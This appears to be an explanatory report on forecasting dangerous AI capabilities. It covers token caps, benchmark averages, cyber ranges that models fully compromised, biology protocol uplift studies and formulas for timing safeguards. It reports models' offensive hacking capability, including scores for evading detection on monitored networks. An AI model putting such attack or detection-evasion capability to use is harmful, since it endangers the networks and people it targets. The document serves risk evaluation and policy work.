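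Models fail some tasks every time unless they can use many tokens. They could solve about 8% of AISI's tasks only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average attempt at the higher limit cost around $10, which many attackers could afford.

A fixed token cap also probably makes the trend in horizons look too slow. Newer AI models make better use of extra tokens than older ones did, so the gap between capped and uncapped performance grows over time. Raising the cap only for new models would make the trend look too fast. The cleanest approach is to run old and new models at several token budgets and fit a separate trend for each budget, but developers have already withdrawn many older models.

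Evidence from outside the laboratory has the same problem. Epoch AI counted publicly recorded software flaws at 21 organisations, most of which had early access to Mythos Preview. Serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for searching for flaws, so the jump could reflect more searching as well as better AI.

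### What an average hides

An average score can hide rapid progress on the tasks that matter most. Eight of the 70 tasks in AISI's historical set are expert tasks. If an AI model went from solving none of them to solving 73%, its average over all 70 would rise by only about eight percentage points.

An average score can also rise while models still fail the hardest tasks. FrontierCyber, a benchmark from Irregular, tests AI models on attacking real software and hardware that contain no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on the benchmark's 226 challenges.

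| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 2.3 |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 0.9 |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 1.1 |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | – |
| All challenges | 15% | 38% | 1.2 |

If the overall score gained another 1.2 logits with each new generation, it would be close to 90% after two more. But that forecast can't be used to predict performance on the Elite challenges, because a model could score about 86% without solving any of them. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 challenges in total and no more than about 17% in any group, so the three easier groups must contain roughly 195 of the 226 challenges. The ability a government most wants to forecast may be attacking fully hardened targets, which GPT-6 Astra could not do successfully, according to Irregular.

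The table also shows that experts can misjudge difficulty in advance, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones. When forecasting a large model's scores, Xu and colleagues instead grouped tasks by AI models' actual success rates. This method would avoid such errors, but it cannot rank tasks that every model fails.

Splitting results by skill is also useful. On a set of smaller tasks, GPT-6 Astra raised the success rate from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws. It scored 52% in evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attack on a monitored network may need all three skills, so the skill that improves most slowly could determine when models can carry one out.

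### From no successes to all successes

AISI's larger tests, called cyber ranges, are simulated networks that an AI model has to take over from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished three of ten attempts when AISI first tested it in April 2026, and no model had finished one before.

Until then, a record of completed attacks would have contained only zeros. Counting steps would have given more warning, because Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 of the 32 steps without finishing. Mythos Preview averaged 22. A later version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten attempts, so the result also improved without a new model release.

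The next test gave much less warning. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with stronger defences and no deliberate way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public could not expect the same results. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

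The share of runs that completed the attack on Zero Energy went from 0% to 100% in one model generation, so no curve fitted to the earlier results could have predicted the jump. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, which puts its true success rate on this range above 78% at 95% confidence. But all 12 runs were on the same network, so they give little information about how often it would succeed on others.

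Once a test reaches 100%, evaluators can still track time and cost. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Unlike a test score, cost has no ceiling to distort the trend. It also matters for risk because more people can afford a cheaper attack.

### Biology has trends but weaker links to harm

AISI has tested AI models released since 2022 on more than 280 open-ended biology questions, on which experts with PhDs averaged 38%. It reports that the models' scores rose from 40% below that average in 2022 to 60% above it in 2025, which implies raw scores of about 23% and 61%. A straight line and a logistic curve would give similar forecasts over most of that range.

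Reporting scores relative to experts can make a bounded score look unbounded. An AI model that answered every biology question correctly would score 163% above the experts. In chemistry, where the experts averaged 48%, the limit is 108%. A forecaster should therefore convert these scores back to raw scores before fitting a curve.

Other biology tests are closer to practical work. AISI first saw AI models write feasible laboratory protocols in late 2024, and checked some of them in a real laboratory. It also found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who used only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). The change in success rate depends on how many people would succeed without AI. The same increase in odds would raise a 10% success rate to 34%, or a 50% success rate to 82%.

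However, someone who can write a protocol may not be able to carry it out, and a real attack would involve further steps that these tests don't cover. The 4.7 is also a single measurement, and forecasting how much AI helps novices would require repeating the experiment with several generations of AI models. AISI says its report "should not be read as a forecast".

Vaccaro and colleagues call the missing quantity uplift, which they define as people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it. Researchers cannot ethically ask people to build weapons, so they have to use safer substitute tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest trusting a substitute only if it predicts results on similar tasks with an R² above 0.25. An R² of 0.25 reduces the typical prediction error by only 13% compared with always guessing the average, so a substitute that passes could still be a poor guide to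 real harm.

The link is imperfect in cyber offence too. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* found that hacking challenges that defeated novices in 2025 had become widely accessible because of AI agents. But RAND points out that such challenges don't account for the help AI gives to defenders.

### Using a trend to trigger safeguards

OpenAI's safety policy sets thresholds for capability. GPT-6 Astra reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, and OpenAI said this required additional safeguards before release, according to SecurityWeek. A developer can apply such a threshold without choosing a curve, but gets no advance notice of when a model will reach it. If safeguards take six months to build, the developer has to delay the release or start work before any AI model reaches the threshold.

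Vaccaro and colleagues propose using forecasts to decide when a developer should run a full trial with human participants. They would use past experiments to relate uplift to ordinary benchmark scores, then predict each new AI model's uplift from its scores. The developer would run a trial if the predicted uplift passed a set limit. This is cheaper than running a trial for every model, but it has the same problems as benchmark scores near 100%.

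A trend in horizons could serve the same purpose. If the dangerous horizon is T, safeguards take m months to prepare and horizons double every D months, work has to begin when the horizon reaches:

trigger = T × 2^(−m/D)

If the dangerous horizon is eight hours and preparation takes six months, the trigger is 4.8 hours when horizons double every eight months and 3.3 hours when they double every 4.7 months. Neither trigger would have helped in spring 2026, because the faster trend put the horizon at about 40 minutes, far below both, just before AI models solved every eight-hour task AISI had.

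A developer can allow for such jumps by adding time to m. To be ready for an AI model seven months ahead of the trend, as Epoch AI estimates Mythos Preview was, the developer would set m to 13 months instead of six. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, this lowers the trigger to 71 minutes. A lower trigger causes more false alarms, which is reasonable if adding safeguards too late is much worse than adding them too early.

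Defenders face a similar deadline. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capability. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The ten-month error in the Cybench forecast is longer than the time defenders now have to prepare. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated within months (Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026).
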